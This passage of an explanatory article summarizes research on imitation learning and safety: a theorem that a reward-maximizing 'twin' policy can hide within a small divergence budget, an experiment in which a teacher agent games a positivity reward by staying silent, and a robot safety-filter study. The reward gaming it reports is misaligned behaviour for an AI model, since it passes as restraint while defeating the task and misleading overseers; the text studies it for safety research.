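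The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable model of the expert and gives simpler ones more weight. Each model has a twin that behaves the same until some event that has never happened before, then switches to maximizing the reward. The recordings fit both equally well, because the event isn't in them. If describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, the twin has about a millionth of the original's weight. A trained system can then follow the twin's policy with a total divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats, however long it goes on maximizing the reward.

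More data doesn't fix this directly, since the recordings still can't rule out a switch at the next new event. It does make simple new events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that in the long run their frequency falls more slowly than any computable rate. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter road conditions missing from their enormous datasets.

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, they trained an agent to play the teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and also served as the clone. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. It had a divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation.

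With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the scoring program rated as neutral and gave half a point. The agent used much of its budget at the start to establish the silence and needed very little to maintain it. With 10 nats, it did the same less consistently. Silent turns were at least as frequent in longer conversations, although the budget per word was smaller.

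Always doing something that a human teacher did once in 22,000 conversations would add about 10 nats of divergence from an accurate clone. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the clone probably made this behavior too likely. The agent was silent because silence earned reward, although saying nothing can look like restraint. A second language model rated the original clone's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons.

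The experiment supports only part of the argument. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no computer can run the ideal imitator, and that the silence didn't confirm their claim that reward-maximizing policies are simple to describe. A tighter limit on divergence helped, since the second model preferred the 10-nat agent to the 20-nat one in 82% of comparisons. The results are a reason to measure divergence over a whole conversation instead of per word, and not to treat a small total as proof of safety.

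Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary clone with an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible model of the expert. As long as the true model is among them, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the expert does, so a system that stays close to the imitator also stays close to the expert. If staying that close leaves no acceptable action, the system asks for help. Nobody yet has a practical way to build this at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a step toward it, but they are reluctant to rely on one where a mistake could be catastrophic.

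### When a safety filter intervenes

Engineers can also write the prohibition and enforce it while the robot is running. A safety filter checks each command and replaces any unsafe one with the closest command that keeps the robot out of danger. The filter leaves the policy unchanged, as did the gate that compared a robot's movements with and without an instruction.

Huang, Chang and colleagues reported in *Intervention-Robust VLA* (November 2026) that such a filter can prevent collisions but still make the robot fail the task. They trained two vision-language-action policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, to put a sponge in a basket and to close a drawer with a real robot arm. In the tests, an obstacle blocked the direct path, and the filter located it with a depth camera and adjusted the arm's movements to avoid it. Each policy trained on 200 demonstrations per task, and each figure below comes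 from 20 runs.

| Policy and task | Completed without filter | Completed with filter | With filter and varied paths | With filter and avoidance examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
| GR00T, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

Without the filter, the policies in the first column hit the obstacle in every run, even when they finished the task. With the filter, no robot hit anything, but π0.5 almost never finished. Huang and colleagues attribute this to covariate shift. The demonstrations followed the direct path, so the policy usually could not continue after the filter pushed the arm aside. GR00T was less affected, and its small gain on the sponge task may be due to chance.

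Demonstrations that reached the goal by several paths restored most of the lost performance. The operators could record these without an obstacle by curving the arm's path or moving it left or right, so that the data covered places where a filter might push the arm. Demonstrations of going around an obstacle worked slightly better overall. The total number of demonstrations was the same in every case, so the improvement came from their variety.

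Even a policy that had copied an expert steering around obstacles did not reliably avoid them without the filter. Without it, π0.5 avoided collisions on the sponge task in 80% of runs after training on varied paths and in 65% after training on avoidance examples. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50% and 35%.

For the cup robot, a filter could keep the arm 20 cm away from someone who is reading. The operator's recordings contain waits only at the resting place, so the robot might fail to continue from 20 cm away once the person reaches out. Demonstrations that start from that distance should help. The engineers would still have to give the filter a way to detect when a person is ready, because the arm's distance from the person is the same whether the person's hand is open or holding a book.
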